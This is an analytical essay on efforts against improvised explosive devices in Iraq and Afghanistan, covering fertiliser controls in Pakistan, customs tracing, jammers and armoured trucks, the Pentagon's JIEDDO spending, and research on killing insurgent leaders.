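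The fertiliser remained legal in Pakistan, where two factories owned by the Fatima Group could make 870,000 tonnes a year. Afghan bombs used an estimated 200 tons of it in 2012, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013). That is about one ton for every 4,000 the factories could produce, too little for a company to notice in its sales figures. HeraldNet's *Fertilizer smuggled into Afghanistan for bombs* reported that small farmers used the vast majority of the rest. When the United States asked Pakistan for a ban of its own, a Pakistani official replied that switching products would cost the manufacturer hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010).

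Seizures of bomb-making chemicals in Afghanistan rose from 30 tons in 2009 to about 440 tons in 2012. Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, who led the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation, took this as a sign that too much was still getting in. His figures support this. In 2012 the coalition seized 341 tons of the fertiliser, more than the bombers were using, yet there were still nearly 14,500 IED events by mid-November. Barbero also told the senators that soldiers kept finding Pakistani blasting caps, a type of detonator, although Pakistani law allowed companies to sell them only to permit holders.

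The seizures probably made bombs more expensive. In Maclean's *Taliban’s explosives capacity diminished*, General Nick Carter, a British commander, cited anecdotal reports that the price of ammonium nitrate had risen tenfold. But fertiliser is cheap to begin with, and the number of IED events kept rising until 2011.

The Americans also pressed the producer. In 2011 Barbero asked the Fatima Group to dye its fertiliser and track where it went. That December its chairman said the company had already stopped supplying dealers in Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border (Hasan, 2011, *Fertiliser or bomb?*). A year later Barbero told the Senate that the producers had been "less than cooperative" and had made only minor changes.

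The company became more helpful in early 2013, after its business in America came under threat. The Washington Times (2013) revealed in January that the group was using $1.3 billion in tax-free bonds to build a plant in Indiana, and the state's governor froze his support. Fatima then put lot numbers on its bags, recorded them in a central database, inspected its dealers and began testing a fertiliser that was harder to detonate. It also stopped sales in both provinces bordering Afghanistan and withdrew stock from 228 dealers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*. One of those provinces was Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, which suggests that the earlier halt had not lasted. Barbero thought that public pressure and the bombings inside Pakistan had also helped persuade the company.

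It is hard to say what this achieved. In December 2012 about 70 per cent of the bombs with homemade explosive contained the fertiliser. By June 2013 the figure was 47 per cent, but another 45 per cent contained a second chemical, which Pakistan imported for its industries. Bomb makers seem to have substituted one for the other, though Fatima's change may not have been the reason. The second chemical had already risen from 13 to 23 per cent of the bombs that specialists examined in the year before Fatima changed course, and Barbero said that insurgents considered it more effective. He also said that there were fewer bombs overall, but called the evidence "pretty anecdotal".

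Pakistan's local bans hurt farmers. IRIN's *Pakistan* (2010), a report from a humanitarian news service, describes men using donkeys to take banned fertiliser around an army checkpoint, hoping to sell it to farmers near the border. Farmers in the tribal areas paid almost double for smuggled supplies, according to Dawn's *Fertiliser-ban in Fata may curb terrorism, but adds to farmers woes*. Such a ban creates a large smuggling trade that serves ordinary farmers, and a few sacks for a bomb maker are easy to hide in it. The Small Arms Survey (2013), a research group, concluded that governments can make the materials for large bombs harder to get, but this is especially difficult in the countries that suffer most.

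Changing the product could avoid some of these burdens. Sandia National Laboratories' *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives* describes a fertiliser that feeds plants but cannot detonate. Sandia, a US government research centre, developed it and gave the formula away instead of patenting it. Nobody would need to check who bought it, but it helps only if producers adopt it and the old kind disappears from the market.

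### The customs programme

Customs officers can sometimes spot what a manufacturer misses, because they handle the goods and the paperwork at the border. In November 2010 the World Customs Organization launched Global Shield with Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office. Participating countries shared information about shipments of 14 explosive precursors to check whether each shipment was legitimate and to look for false declarations and front companies. Police and customs services already did this for drug ingredients, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard that there had been no equivalent for explosives.

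By December 2012 the programme had 93 member countries and had led to 49 seizures totalling about 140 tonnes. The total had passed 580 tonnes by May 2025, according to the World Customs Organization's *WCO’s Global Shield Symposium concludes with call to reaffirm global commitment*, and later passed 660, according to the World Border Security Congress' *International Customs crackdown stops tonnes of dual-use materials*. That is a small total for some 15 years of work, since forces in Afghanistan seized about two-thirds as much in 2012 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the programme also trained more than 4,300 officers and may have deterred smugglers. But customs officers mainly check declared goods at official crossings, and much of the Afghan trade was undeclared and bypassed those crossings. The programme is now closing. It held its final workshop in Ecuador in 2026, according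 to the World Customs Organization's *Strengthening Regional Capacities to Counter IED Threats*.

### Blocking a supply and learning whom to warn

Tracing can show investigators whom to warn, but it was far too slow to block a supply, which requires finding the buyer while he is still buying. Islamic State often had goods within months of their lawful sale, but the Istanbul distributor did not point out the six-tonne order until June 2019, more than four years after the sale. By then the group had lost its territory. Turkish police got to the phone dealers much sooner by watching them, and arrested them in July 2015. One of the brothers says he was released after 17 months because his sales records cleared him.

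Tracing works better as a way to learn which companies to warn, because it can be slow and miss most of the goods as long as it leads to a company that is still selling. The Istanbul distributor now records its sales by batch, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Upstream IED Prevention*. The same group's *Stopping at Source* reports that Indian explosives makers promised tighter controls after the 2016 findings, and that India's exports of commercial explosives to Lebanon fell significantly. In West Africa, the investigators traced 14 seizures of explosives in three countries to one mining company, which then began working with the manufacturer on better security. Only three of those seizures had a confirmed link to terrorism, and most explosives that go missing in the region probably end up in illegal mines.

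A warning has no effect on goods that have already been diverted. In 2022 the investigators examined detonating cord that security forces had taken from Islamic State cells in north-east Syria, and all of it came from the shipments of 2012 to 2015. The cells may have been unable to get newer cord, which would be evidence that the Indian controls worked. But the group was much smaller by then, and the cells may still have had enough old cord.

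A warning also doesn't help when the company named on a part did not make it. The investigators found 22 counterfeit transistors in Iraq labelled as made by the chip maker STMicroelectronics, so the company had no sales records to search. Mike Lewis, a former head of investigations at Conflict Armament Research, said in 2021 that investigators could track even parts that no control list covers, "if the record keeping is right and the marking is right".

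## Did jammers, detectors and armour defeat the bombs?

Because the parts kept arriving, American soldiers had to deal with bombs already in the road. Jammers, detectors and armour saved many of their lives but did not defeat the bombs, because insurgents adapted cheaply and kept placing more. The Pentagon spent billions of dollars on this equipment but kept poor records of what worked, so it is less clear which equipment was worth buying.

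### From 12 people to $4 billion a year

The US Army set up a 12-person task force against IEDs in 2003. Deaths from the bombs in Iraq rose from 50 that year to 400 in 2005, according to a 2011 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity. In 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, asked for something like the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon expanded the task force to all the services in 2005 and created the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in February 2006.

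Congress increased funding from $100 million in fiscal year 2004 to $1.3 billion in 2005, $3.6 billion in 2006 and $4.4 billion in 2007, then provided $4.3 billion in 2008, according to the House Armed Services Committee. By September 2008 about 3,100 people worked for JIEDDO or on its projects. Two years later it had 1,666 contractors and only 252 soldiers and civil servants.

JIEDDO put 56 per cent of its 2007 and 2008 money into defeating the bombs themselves, 30 per cent into attacking the networks behind them, 12 per cent into training and 2 per cent into its own staff and offices. The 2 per cent figure was probably too low. When senators later asked for a full count of personnel costs in the 2011 budget, JIEDDO found $420 million in other parts of the budget, on top of the $215 million it had listed under staff and infrastructure.

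These shares also understate US spending on defeating the device, because the armed services paid for most of the new armoured vehicles themselves. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* puts the cost of one family of armoured trucks at $45 billion, more than three times what Congress had given JIEDDO and its predecessors by 2008.

The official aim was to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence". Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, JIEDDO's second director, did not expect to remove them from the battlefield, but he wanted to make bombing so risky and expensive that insurgents would move on to something else. That is a much harder test than whether a piece of equipment saves lives.

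### Why jamming worked, and why bombers changed their triggers

Bombers in Iraq set off many of their bombs by radio, which let them watch a convoy from a distance and choose the moment to attack. A jammer on a vehicle transmits interference on the same frequencies, which keeps the bomb's receiver from picking up the signal. The Center for Public Integrity strongly criticized JIEDDO but reported that nobody doubted jammers had blocked attacks and saved soldiers' lives.

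A jammer works only against bombs that use radio, and only on the frequencies it covers. Insurgents could change frequency, or go back to wires and to switches that a passing vehicle sets off. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017), a study of bombs in Afghanistan, reports that insurgents changed the trigger. A revised version (2018) adds that the new triggers cost about as much as the old ones.

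Switching from radio triggers to wires and pressure switches had some disadvantages for the bombers. A wire can lead soldiers back to the person holding the other end, and a farmer's cart can set off a pressure switch meant for an army truck. So jamming was useful even when it only pushed bombers towards these triggers. But a bomber could make the switch with the next device, while the Americans had to update or replace equipment on thousands of vehicles.

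By November 2008 JIEDDO had fielded more than 37,000 jammers and spent over $2.3 billion on jamming, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The Center for Public Integrity gives higher figures of 47,000 jammers bought by 2008 and a cost of more than $3 billion. Every American military vehicle that left a base in Iraq or Afghanistan was supposed to be protected by a jammer.

JIEDDO did not test all of the early jammers with the vehicles and equipment around them. Some jammed the radios of the units they were protecting, and troops had to choose whether to switch off the jammer or the radio. Others interfered with satellite navigation or the radio links to drones. In 2007 JIEDDO fielded a jammer for soldiers on foot at the request of the regional command, although neither the Army nor the Marines had asked for one. Soldiers in Iraq said it was too heavy. Todd Bowers, a Marine who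 served in Afghanistan in 2009, said his unit's jammers were usually broken.

### The same pattern with detectors, rollers and armour

Insurgents also found ways around much of the other equipment. American vehicles began pushing heavy rollers ahead of them to set off pressure-triggered bombs early, but between 2006 and 2007 bombers rearranged their devices so that the explosion still caught the vehicle. Troops in Afghanistan received large numbers of metal detectors, so the Taliban built bombs with little or no metal. JIEDDO then deployed ground-penetrating radar in 2010 to find those. The Nyala, an armoured vehicle used by Canadian troops, seemed to resist the usual bombs until the Taliban made bigger ones.

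Trebbi and colleagues take these cases as evidence that the equipment was useful when it arrived and lost some of its value as insurgents adapted. That seems right, though people are more likely to report a striking countermove than a device that kept working.

JIEDDO looked for a way out of this cycle, ideally a machine that could find bombs from a safe distance. In 2006 it investigated 857 technologies for dealing with the devices themselves, started work on 282 and fielded 52. The deputy defense secretary authorised $30 million for a machine that fired artificial lightning to set off buried bombs, but the Pentagon eventually abandoned the project.

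None of this produced the breakthrough. Lieutenant General Michael Oates, JIEDDO's third director, told the Center for Public Integrity that the best detectors were still dogs with their handlers, local informants and the eyes of trained soldiers. But the dogs in Bowers's unit had not been trained to find ammonium nitrate, the main ingredient of homemade bombs in Afghanistan. When his convoy reached a suspicious stretch of road, two Marines walked ahead with hand-held metal detectors, a search Bowers compared to "searching for pennies on the beach".

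### Three accounts of how well the defences worked

A common measure of success is the find-and-clear rate, the share of placed bombs that troops find and make safe before they explode. Another is how much harm the bombs do. The Center for Public Integrity reported on the find-and-clear rate in early 2011. Jason Shell, a US Navy bomb disposal officer who had served in both wars, looked at both measures in *How the IED Won* (2017). Trebbi and colleagues used military records that the Pentagon had recently declassified.

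| Account | Period and place | Bombs found before they exploded | Harm from the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Public Integrity | JIEDDO's first five years, 2006 to early 2011 | Roughly 50%, with a small recent improvement | No comparable measure |
| Shell | Iraq and Afghanistan, from the start of each war to 2011 | Rose from 40% to 60% | Attacks per casualty rose from five to 20 in Iraq but fell from 14 to 11 in Afghanistan through 2010 |
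| Trebbi and colleagues | Afghanistan, 2006 to 2014 | No improvement | About 30% of explosions that hit coalition troops caused casualties, with no clear trend |

Trebbi and colleagues had the most detailed data. Their records give each event's location to within several metres, its time to within the hour, and whether the bomb exploded. For explosions, they also show whom the bomb hit and whether it killed or wounded anyone or damaged a vehicle. The 94,679 events were 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops found and cleared, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or materials. Excluding stores, troops cleared about 54 per cent of the placed bombs in the records.

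The researchers then tested whether a bomb became less likely to explode over the years. They adjusted for location and month because some areas were much more dangerous than others and most full-time fighters left for the winter. They found no significant trend in their main analysis. In a second statistical model, the estimated chance of an explosion rose slightly, from around 37 to 40 per cent.

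They also estimated how the share of explosions that caused casualties changed over time for each kind of target. If 30 per cent of explosions hurt coalition troops in 2006, their estimate implies 32.5 per cent in 2014, a difference that could be due to chance. Better armour should have lowered that share. The casualty rate rose for Afghan forces, who often travelled in ordinary pickup trucks.

The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shell's count runs from the earliest months of the wars, before JIEDDO existed, to the end of 2011, several months after the Center published. If troops improved from 40 to 50 per cent by 2006 and then to 60 per cent during 2011, both accounts could be correct. This timing is only a guess, and the Afghan records show no lasting gain of this kind.

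Shell's most impressive figure comes from Iraq, which Trebbi and colleagues did not study. In Afghanistan, his own numbers show that bombers needed fewer attacks to cause a casualty in 2010 than before. The two accounts also cannot be based on the same counts. If three in ten explosions hurt somebody, bombers need only three or four explosions to cause casualties once, but Shell reports 11 to 14 attacks per casualty. He does not define an attack, so his count may include bombs that troops found or that went off with nobody nearby.

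The Afghan result may also understate progress against the bombs. The trend in explosions combines bombs encountered by coalition troops with those encountered by Afghan soldiers and police, who had worse equipment and took over much of the fighting after 2010. Coalition troops could therefore have become better at finding bombs while the national average stayed flat. The records also miss unreported explosions. If reporting improved over the years, as the researchers expect, the records would include more of the later explosions, which would hide some of the progress in clearing bombs.

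The study did find one clear local improvement, in Panjwai, a part of Kandahar province with 6,673 recorded events. The share of bombs that exploded there fell by about three percentage points a year. Troops combined new equipment with foot patrols, development aid and efforts to win over residents. The bombs that did explode were as harmful as before, so the gain came from finding more bombs before they went off. But Panjwai is a single area that the researchers picked out as a success, and they can't separate the effect of the patrols from that of the equipment.

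### Why a better ratio can leave casualties unchanged

JIEDDO and Pentagon officials often measured success by the number of bombs it took to cause one American casualty. As this number rose in Iraq, they argued that the enemy had to work harder. The House Armed Services Committee objected that insurgents could cause as many casualties as before, or more, by placing enough additional bombs.

Suppose insurgents place 1,000 bombs a month and cause one casualty for every five bombs, or 200 casualties. Better armour and jammers then raise the number of bombs per casualty from five to 20, the improvement that Shell reports for Iraq. If the insurgents still place 1,000 bombs a month, casualties fall to 50. But if they place 4,000, casualties return to 200, even though the official measure, bombs per casualty, has improved fourfold.

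The defences could still be valuable in that last case. If the insurgents would have placed 4,000 bombs anyway, there would have been 800 casualties without the better equipment. If they placed the additional bombs only because the old number had stopped working, the equipment made them do more work but did not reduce casualties. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened. Anyone who judged defences against AI-assisted attacks by the share of attempts they blocked would face the same problem.

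The extra work also cost insurgents little. Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. Twenty such bombs cost $5,300, about 1 per cent of the vehicle's price. He adds that the bombs became cheaper over the course of the wars while armour, jammers and detectors became more expensive. Quadrupling the number of bombs that insurgents needed was therefore nowhere near enough to achieve Metz's goal of making them give up.

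In Iraq, casualties fell steeply only when insurgents launched fewer attacks. IED attacks dropped sharply from June 2007, six months after the United States began sending more troops and just as Sunni tribesmen were increasingly turning against the insurgents. The House committee also mentions a new military strategy, stronger Iraqi forces and a ceasefire by the militia leader Muqtada al-Sadr. Jammers and armour made each attack less dangerous, but there is little reason to think they caused the drop in attacks.

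In Afghanistan, by contrast, coalition casualties from bombs rose after 2010, when more troops arrived and more of them patrolled on foot, without the protection of vehicle armour. In 2012, as Afghan forces took the lead, the share of coalition casualties caused by bombs fell from 60 to 40 per cent, but IED attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124 per cent. Coalition casualties alone would have given a misleading impression of success, because much of the danger had moved to Afghan soldiers and police.

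### What would have happened without the equipment?

The spending may have prevented casualties even though the casualty rate stayed flat. Trebbi and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which the attacker's chance of success is the attacker's capability divided by the two sides' combined capability. If the attacker has 40 units and the defender has 60, the chance is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. If both sides double their capability, it is 80 out of 200, which is still 40 per cent. If only the attacker does, it rises to 80 out of 140, or 57 per cent, and this is the increase that the defender's spending prevents.

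In the model, each side also learns from what the other has already deployed, so some of the money spent on defence eventually helps the attacker. This shows how the success rate can stay flat despite heavy spending, but not that this is what happened in Afghanistan. The researchers tried for more than two years to get detailed data on the defences declassified, but learned that it was too sensitive to release. They infer that insurgents adapted, because it seems very unlikely that the new equipment was useless from the start.

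Trebbi and colleagues nevertheless made a rough estimate of what the equipment had prevented. The Afghan police's equipment had changed little, and bombs had become more harmful to them over time. If coalition casualty rates had risen as fast, another 849 attacks would have caused casualties. They valued a soldier's life at $10 million, put the spending at $80 billion, and calculated that the benefit was only 10 to 15 per cent of the cost.

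They call these figures conjectures, and the percentage is especially doubtful. It values every casualty as a life lost, although most casualties were wounded, which overstates the benefit. On the other hand, the $80 billion probably includes equipment for Iraq, while the 849 attacks are only in Afghanistan. The comparison with the police is also doubtful, because insurgents may have built bigger bombs in response to the coalition's better armour, and a bigger bomb does even more damage to a pickup truck. In that case, the coalition's equipment caused some of the rise in police casualties that the estimate uses to measure the equipment's benefits.

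### The dispute over mine-resistant trucks

The most expensive equipment was the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull designed to withstand explosions from below. In 2007 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, made it the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and manufacturers eventually built 27,000. In 2008, according to Diplomatic Courier, the casualty rate was 6 per cent for troops in MRAPs, 15 per cent for those in M1 Abrams tanks and 22 per cent for those in Humvees with added armour. By these figures, the MRAP appears to have been a clear success.

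Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, examined whether army units lost fewer soldiers after they received better vehicles. They used monthly records of deaths and vehicles for about a fifth of the army's battalions in one theatre of war over 71 months. They compared light vehicles costing about $50,000, medium ones costing $170,000 and heavy ones, including MRAPs, costing $600,000. Because the army might have sent the best vehicles to the most dangerous places, their preferred estimates adjusted for lasting differences between units, and some also adjusted for conditions in each province in each month.

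They counted a vehicle as cost-effective if it saved a life for less than $7.5 million, a common official and academic value for a life. Replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones cost about $561,000 a month, including transport, fuel and maintenance, so it had to save roughly one life every 13 months to meet that threshold. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones cost another $1.2 million a month, so it had to save roughly one more life every six months.

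For infantry, the medium vehicles probably passed this test. Their estimated cost per life saved ranged from $1.1 million to $24.6 million, and two of the three preferred estimates were below $2 million. The heavy vehicles saved about as many lives as the medium ones, so the extra money appeared to save almost no additional lives. Neither type helped administrative units, which faced less danger. Deaths rose in armoured and cavalry units, apparently because soldiers made some journeys in the new trucks instead of in tracked vehicles with even more armour.

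Most of these estimates are imprecise, and the MRAPs arrived after the fighting had died down, when there were few deaths left to prevent. When Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly adjusted for this, the cost per life saved by giving MRAPs to infantry fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million. On that calculation, MRAPs would have been well worth buying for a more violent period. The study is therefore decent evidence against giving them to everyone in a quiet year, but it provides little evidence about their effect in the middle of a bombing campaign.

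The economists published their argument in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2012, and the Pentagon's MRAP office rejected it within days. *MRAP Money* (Bertuca 2012) reports that the office's spokeswoman said the economists had not seen the classified results of hundreds of tests or the data the office had collected in the war zones. Outsiders cannot check whether that evidence supports the office, though she may well be right that the economists had not seen it. Test results could also show that a truck survives a given explosion without showing whether units with the truck lost fewer people.

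Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, objected more specifically in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013) that Rohlfs and Sullivan had not considered what killed the soldiers or compared how well each vehicle survived an attack. This is a serious gap, because a soldier's death on foot is not evidence that a truck protects its occupants poorly. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered that counting deaths per attack ignores how vehicles change when, where and how attacks happen. If bombers respond to a stronger truck by building larger bombs or attacking someone else, only the unit's total casualties will show the effect.

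The two sides were partly answering different questions. Someone about to drive down a mined road should want an MRAP, but a general deciding how to spend $45 billion also has to consider soldiers on foot, how the bombers will respond and what else the money could buy. The trucks were bulky and hard to manoeuvre, and the economists recommended giving them only to the units in the heaviest fighting, according to Breaking Defense (2012).

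### The missing evidence, and the case for taking risks

Auditors repeatedly asked JIEDDO which of its projects worked. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) told Congress that JIEDDO had neither the means nor the reliable data to judge its own effectiveness. A year later, Inside Defense reported, the auditors found that JIEDDO could count its activities but still could not reliably measure their overall effect. In one case JIEDDO did not analyse useful data it had from a research institute, and officials told the auditors that the data would not demonstrate effectiveness.

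By 2012 GAO had counted 1,340 anti-IED projects across the Pentagon since 2008, of which JIEDDO ran 596. JIEDDO could not supply information on cost or effectiveness for four-fifths of its projects, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Counter-IED efforts still beset by poor oversight and duplication* (2012). GAO also found 107 projects in 19 organisations on bombs triggered by mobile phone. The Pentagon replied that projects could look alike and do different jobs, and said that its many chemical sensors, for example, detected different chemicals. GAO answered that without a complete list of projects nobody could tell how different they were.

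JIEDDO changed its name in 2015 and again in 2016, when the Pentagon put it under an older agency, but the problem persisted. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) describes a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that the armed services and commanders had not supplied enough data to show whether some of the projects worked. Officials replied that they had assessed some of the equipment, but acknowledged that in some cases they had too little data. GAO's *Improvised Threats* (2018) found that the organisation had entered fewer than a third of its research projects in the database Pentagon researchers use to share results.

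Some of this is understandable. A patrol under threat has little interest in bringing someone along to record which frequencies it jams, and a soldier can't report a bomb that failed to explode without anyone noticing. Even with perfect records of each device, analysts would have had to separate its effect from changes in troop numbers, local politics and the enemy's plans.

Oates also defended the failures. He compared himself to a venture capitalist, who backs many projects knowing that some will fail, and said, "Some call that waste — I call it risk." The House Armed Services Committee largely agreed and recommended that the Pentagon keep tolerating failed projects in proportion to the urgency of the threat, since waiting for certainty would also lead to deaths. JIEDDO aimed to develop a countermeasure within four to 12 months, which is very fast for a military purchase.

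This argument justifies funding a jammer before anyone is sure that it works, but not failing to check afterwards, because venture capitalists learn which companies went bankrupt and stop funding them. Bill Solis, who directed GAO's work on the subject, wanted JIEDDO to be able to identify equipment that didn't work and tell the services to stop buying it, but JIEDDO could not do this for hundreds of projects.

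## Did going after the people who made and placed the bombs work?

Killing and capturing members of bomb networks sometimes made the bombs less deadly, but there is little evidence that this alone made them rarer. In several conflicts, attacks rose after strikes on the people behind them. The steepest fall in bombings came in Iraq after mid-2007, when many insurgents changed sides and told American troops where to find the workshops and the bombs.

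### Why remove people instead of bombs?

A metal detector finds one bomb at a time, and insurgents can cheaply plant another. Catching a bomb-maker could prevent all the bombs that person would have built later. Shell adds that troops on a raid choose the time and place and usually have the advantage, whereas the best they can hope for when they meet a roadside bomb is that nothing happens.

A raid should achieve more when the captured person is harder to replace. Many people can dig a hole beside a road, but fewer can raise money abroad or build a device that works reliably. Insurgent groups in Iraq often hired cells of specialists for single attacks, according to OODA Loop's *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices*. A builder who worked for several groups was therefore a valuable target, but a group that lost its usual builder could perhaps hire another.

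There is some evidence that skill matters. *Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) compared the Provisional IRA's local brigades from 1970 to 1998. Brigades with more technical expertise were better at killing their preferred targets, and their bombs killed fewer civilians, whose deaths the IRA's leaders wanted to avoid.

The American military also attacked people as they placed bombs. A unit called Task Force Odin flew planes and drones over Iraqi highways and sent back video to guide the strikes. Duncan Hunter, a congressman and former Marine, told the Center for Public Integrity that the best time to stop a bomb was while it was being placed. A strike then prevents that bomb, but the person it removes is probably the easiest member of the cell to replace.

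### From a recovered bomb to a name

Bombs that troops recover can carry fingerprints and other traces of the people who handled them, so clearing a bomb intact preserves evidence. Analysts can compare these traces with the records of people soldiers have already detained. They can also link several bombs to the same person before they identify that person.

JIEDDO opened an intelligence centre in 2006 to combine this evidence with other information and help units in the field attack bomb networks. By 2012 it needed 1,359 people, of whom 1,301 were contractors, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Investigation of Hotline Allegation of a Questionable Intelligence Activity* (2014). In June 2010 alone, JIEDDO signed contracts with Lockheed Martin worth $460 million for analysis at the centre.

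Shell reports the most concrete result. In 18 months around the 2007 troop increase in Iraq, JIEDDO combined biometric evidence from bombs with other intelligence to support operations that killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists". The figure doesn't show how many of the 691 built bombs, how quickly the networks replaced them, or how many attacks their removal prevented.

Good information was useless if it didn't reach the right officials. The inspector general quotes a press report about two men whom Iraqi forces arrested in 2006, one of whom had allegedly been an insurgent since 2003. The United States admitted both as refugees in 2009, and the FBI began investigating the alleged insurgent that September.

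### What happened after strikes on leaders

The effect of killing a leader is hard to measure because governments often try it at a turning point in a war. If violence then falls, it might have fallen anyway. To get around this, two researchers compared successful attempts with near misses, since luck often decides whether a leader survives. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, for example, escaped a car bomb in the 1990s because his schedule changed shortly before the journey and he rode with a different driver. If hits and misses are otherwise alike, any difference in what follows should be due to the loss of the leader.

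*Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Johnston, 2010) examined 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1974 and 2003. These included 118 attempts to kill or capture a group's top leader, of which 46 succeeded. Johnston left out cases in which the leader had fled well beforehand, because a failure caused by a tip-off isn't due to chance. After a success, the war was more likely to end quickly and the government was more likely to win. Fewer people died, and insurgents started fewer violent incidents, though the evidence for this last effect was weaker.

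In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) found the opposite effect on attacks. The study covers American drone strikes on 13 groups in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Reports described a named target as a leader in 137 strikes, but an independent Stanford University project recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of them. Officials have a reason to exaggerate the importance of someone they have killed, so Rigterink relied mainly on those 45 strikes, of which 15 killed the leader and 30 missed.

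After a hit, a group carried out more attacks worldwide than after a miss. The increase was between 48 and 70 per cent in three of the following six months and was not statistically significant in the other three. Differences in press coverage are unlikely to explain the increase. If hits had no effect, journalists would have had to report every attack after a hit but only about 65 per cent of those after a miss for even one month to show a significant increase.

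Rigterink's explanation is that leaders had been holding their followers back. Senior members tend to worry more than their followers about losing public support. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for instance, repeatedly told its affiliates to kill fewer Muslim civilians. A new leader may have less authority and may be afraid to hold meetings or use a phone. If so, killing a leader should be followed by more attacks on civilians, more unclaimed attacks, and more infighting, and Rigterink found all three. But attacks on military targets and claimed attacks also rose, which suggests that some groups were showing they could still fight.

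Both studies may be right, because a group could attack more often for six months and still lose the war sooner. Johnston also looked only at the most powerful person in each group, whereas, judging by Rigterink's figures, only two of the 15 successful strikes killed someone who had ever been first in command. With so small a sample, a few unusual cases could have affected Rigterink's estimates considerably.

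The amount of force may matter as well. Eastin and Gade (2018), in *Beheading the Hydra*, studied violence against insurgents in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. As this violence increased, insurgent attacks first rose and then fell. They argue that moderate force gave insurgents a chance to show their resolve and win support, while heavy force left them with too few fighters and made civilians more concerned with their own safety than with their grievances. A commander can't know beforehand how much force it would take before attacks began to fall, and may have to frighten a lot of civilians to reach that level.

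None of these three studies counts bombings separately. Johnston measured how campaigns ended, deaths on all sides, and violent incidents of every kind. Rigterink counted all terrorist attacks, and Eastin and Gade counted all insurgent attacks. Their results could therefore hold for shootings and kidnappings but not for bombings, which depend more on specialists.

### What happened to the IRA's bombs

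In *Counterterrorism Killings and Provisional IRA Bombings, 1970-1998*, Gill, Piazza and Horgan (2016) counted the Provisional IRA's bombings and separated security force killings of IRA members alone from those in which civilians also died. Killings of IRA members alone had little or no effect on the number of bombings. When the security forces killed civilians too, the IRA carried out more bombings and specifically targeted civilians in some of them.

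The brigade study by Gill and colleagues measured deaths from bombs instead. Killing IRA members was associated with fewer of these deaths, which is the best evidence here that attacking a network can limit the damage. But it also made a brigade more likely to kill at least one civilian with a bomb in a given year. Killing innocent Catholics in a brigade's county was followed by more deaths from bombs, including more civilian deaths.

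These results suggest that after losing members, the IRA bombed about as often as before, but its bombs killed fewer people and its bombers became less careful. Less experienced people may have taken over the work, which would fit the theory that skill is harder to replace than willingness. However, the two studies show associations and can't establish that inexperience was the cause.

### Did the military target the wrong people?

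An analyst who had studied bomb-placing networks for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, told the Center for Public Integrity that the American military was targeting "exactly the wrong people". He said that his report showed whom to target instead, that JIEDDO "wasn't interested", and that he had resigned in frustration.

His claim is hard to judge. He spoke anonymously because he still did business with the Pentagon, and the Center's article doesn't explain whom he wanted to target. JIEDDO said it didn't analyse the institute's data because they would not demonstrate effectiveness, which could mean that the data were unsuitable or that officials disliked what they showed. But JIEDDO could not reliably measure its own results, so it would have struggled to show that the analyst was wrong.

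*No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy* (Cockburn, 2026) supports his general concern. It describes a secret 2007 study by an intelligence cell at the US Army's headquarters in Baghdad. The study covered several hundred killings of insurgent leaders and found that attacks on American forces in the immediate neighbourhood then rose by an average of 40 per cent. This resembles Rigterink's result, but the army may have been killing leaders where the fighting was already getting worse, and Cockburn mentions no comparison with failed attempts.

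### Local informants and civilian deaths

Residents often know who is digging beside the road. Oates, JIEDDO's director in late 2010, credited tips from locals, along with more search teams and aerial surveillance, for recent progress against bombs in Afghanistan. A tip may lead troops to a bomb they haven't found, whereas a fingerprint can identify someone who handled one they already have.

Former insurgents knew even more. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro describe in *Testing the Surge* how Sunni fighters in Iraq who changed sides told the Americans who belonged to al-Qaeda in Iraq, how its cells worked, and where it kept its safe houses, bomb workshops and roadside bombs. Earlier groups had tried to change sides but failed and suffered badly, because American troops could not protect them from retaliation. People were much more willing to give information when they expected to survive doing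 so.

Operations that kill civilians could reduce these tips and win recruits for the insurgents. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, tested this by comparing districts with similar earlier trends in violence. In Afghanistan, a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about one more violent incident in an average-sized district over the next six weeks, and violence stayed higher for six months.

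The timing and location of the increase in violence suggest revenge. The researchers found no short-term effect, whereas violence should have risen almost at once if residents had simply stopped giving tips. The increase occurred where people had experienced the harm locally. Distant incidents such as errant air strikes had no effect, though they should have if insurgent propaganda had been the cause.

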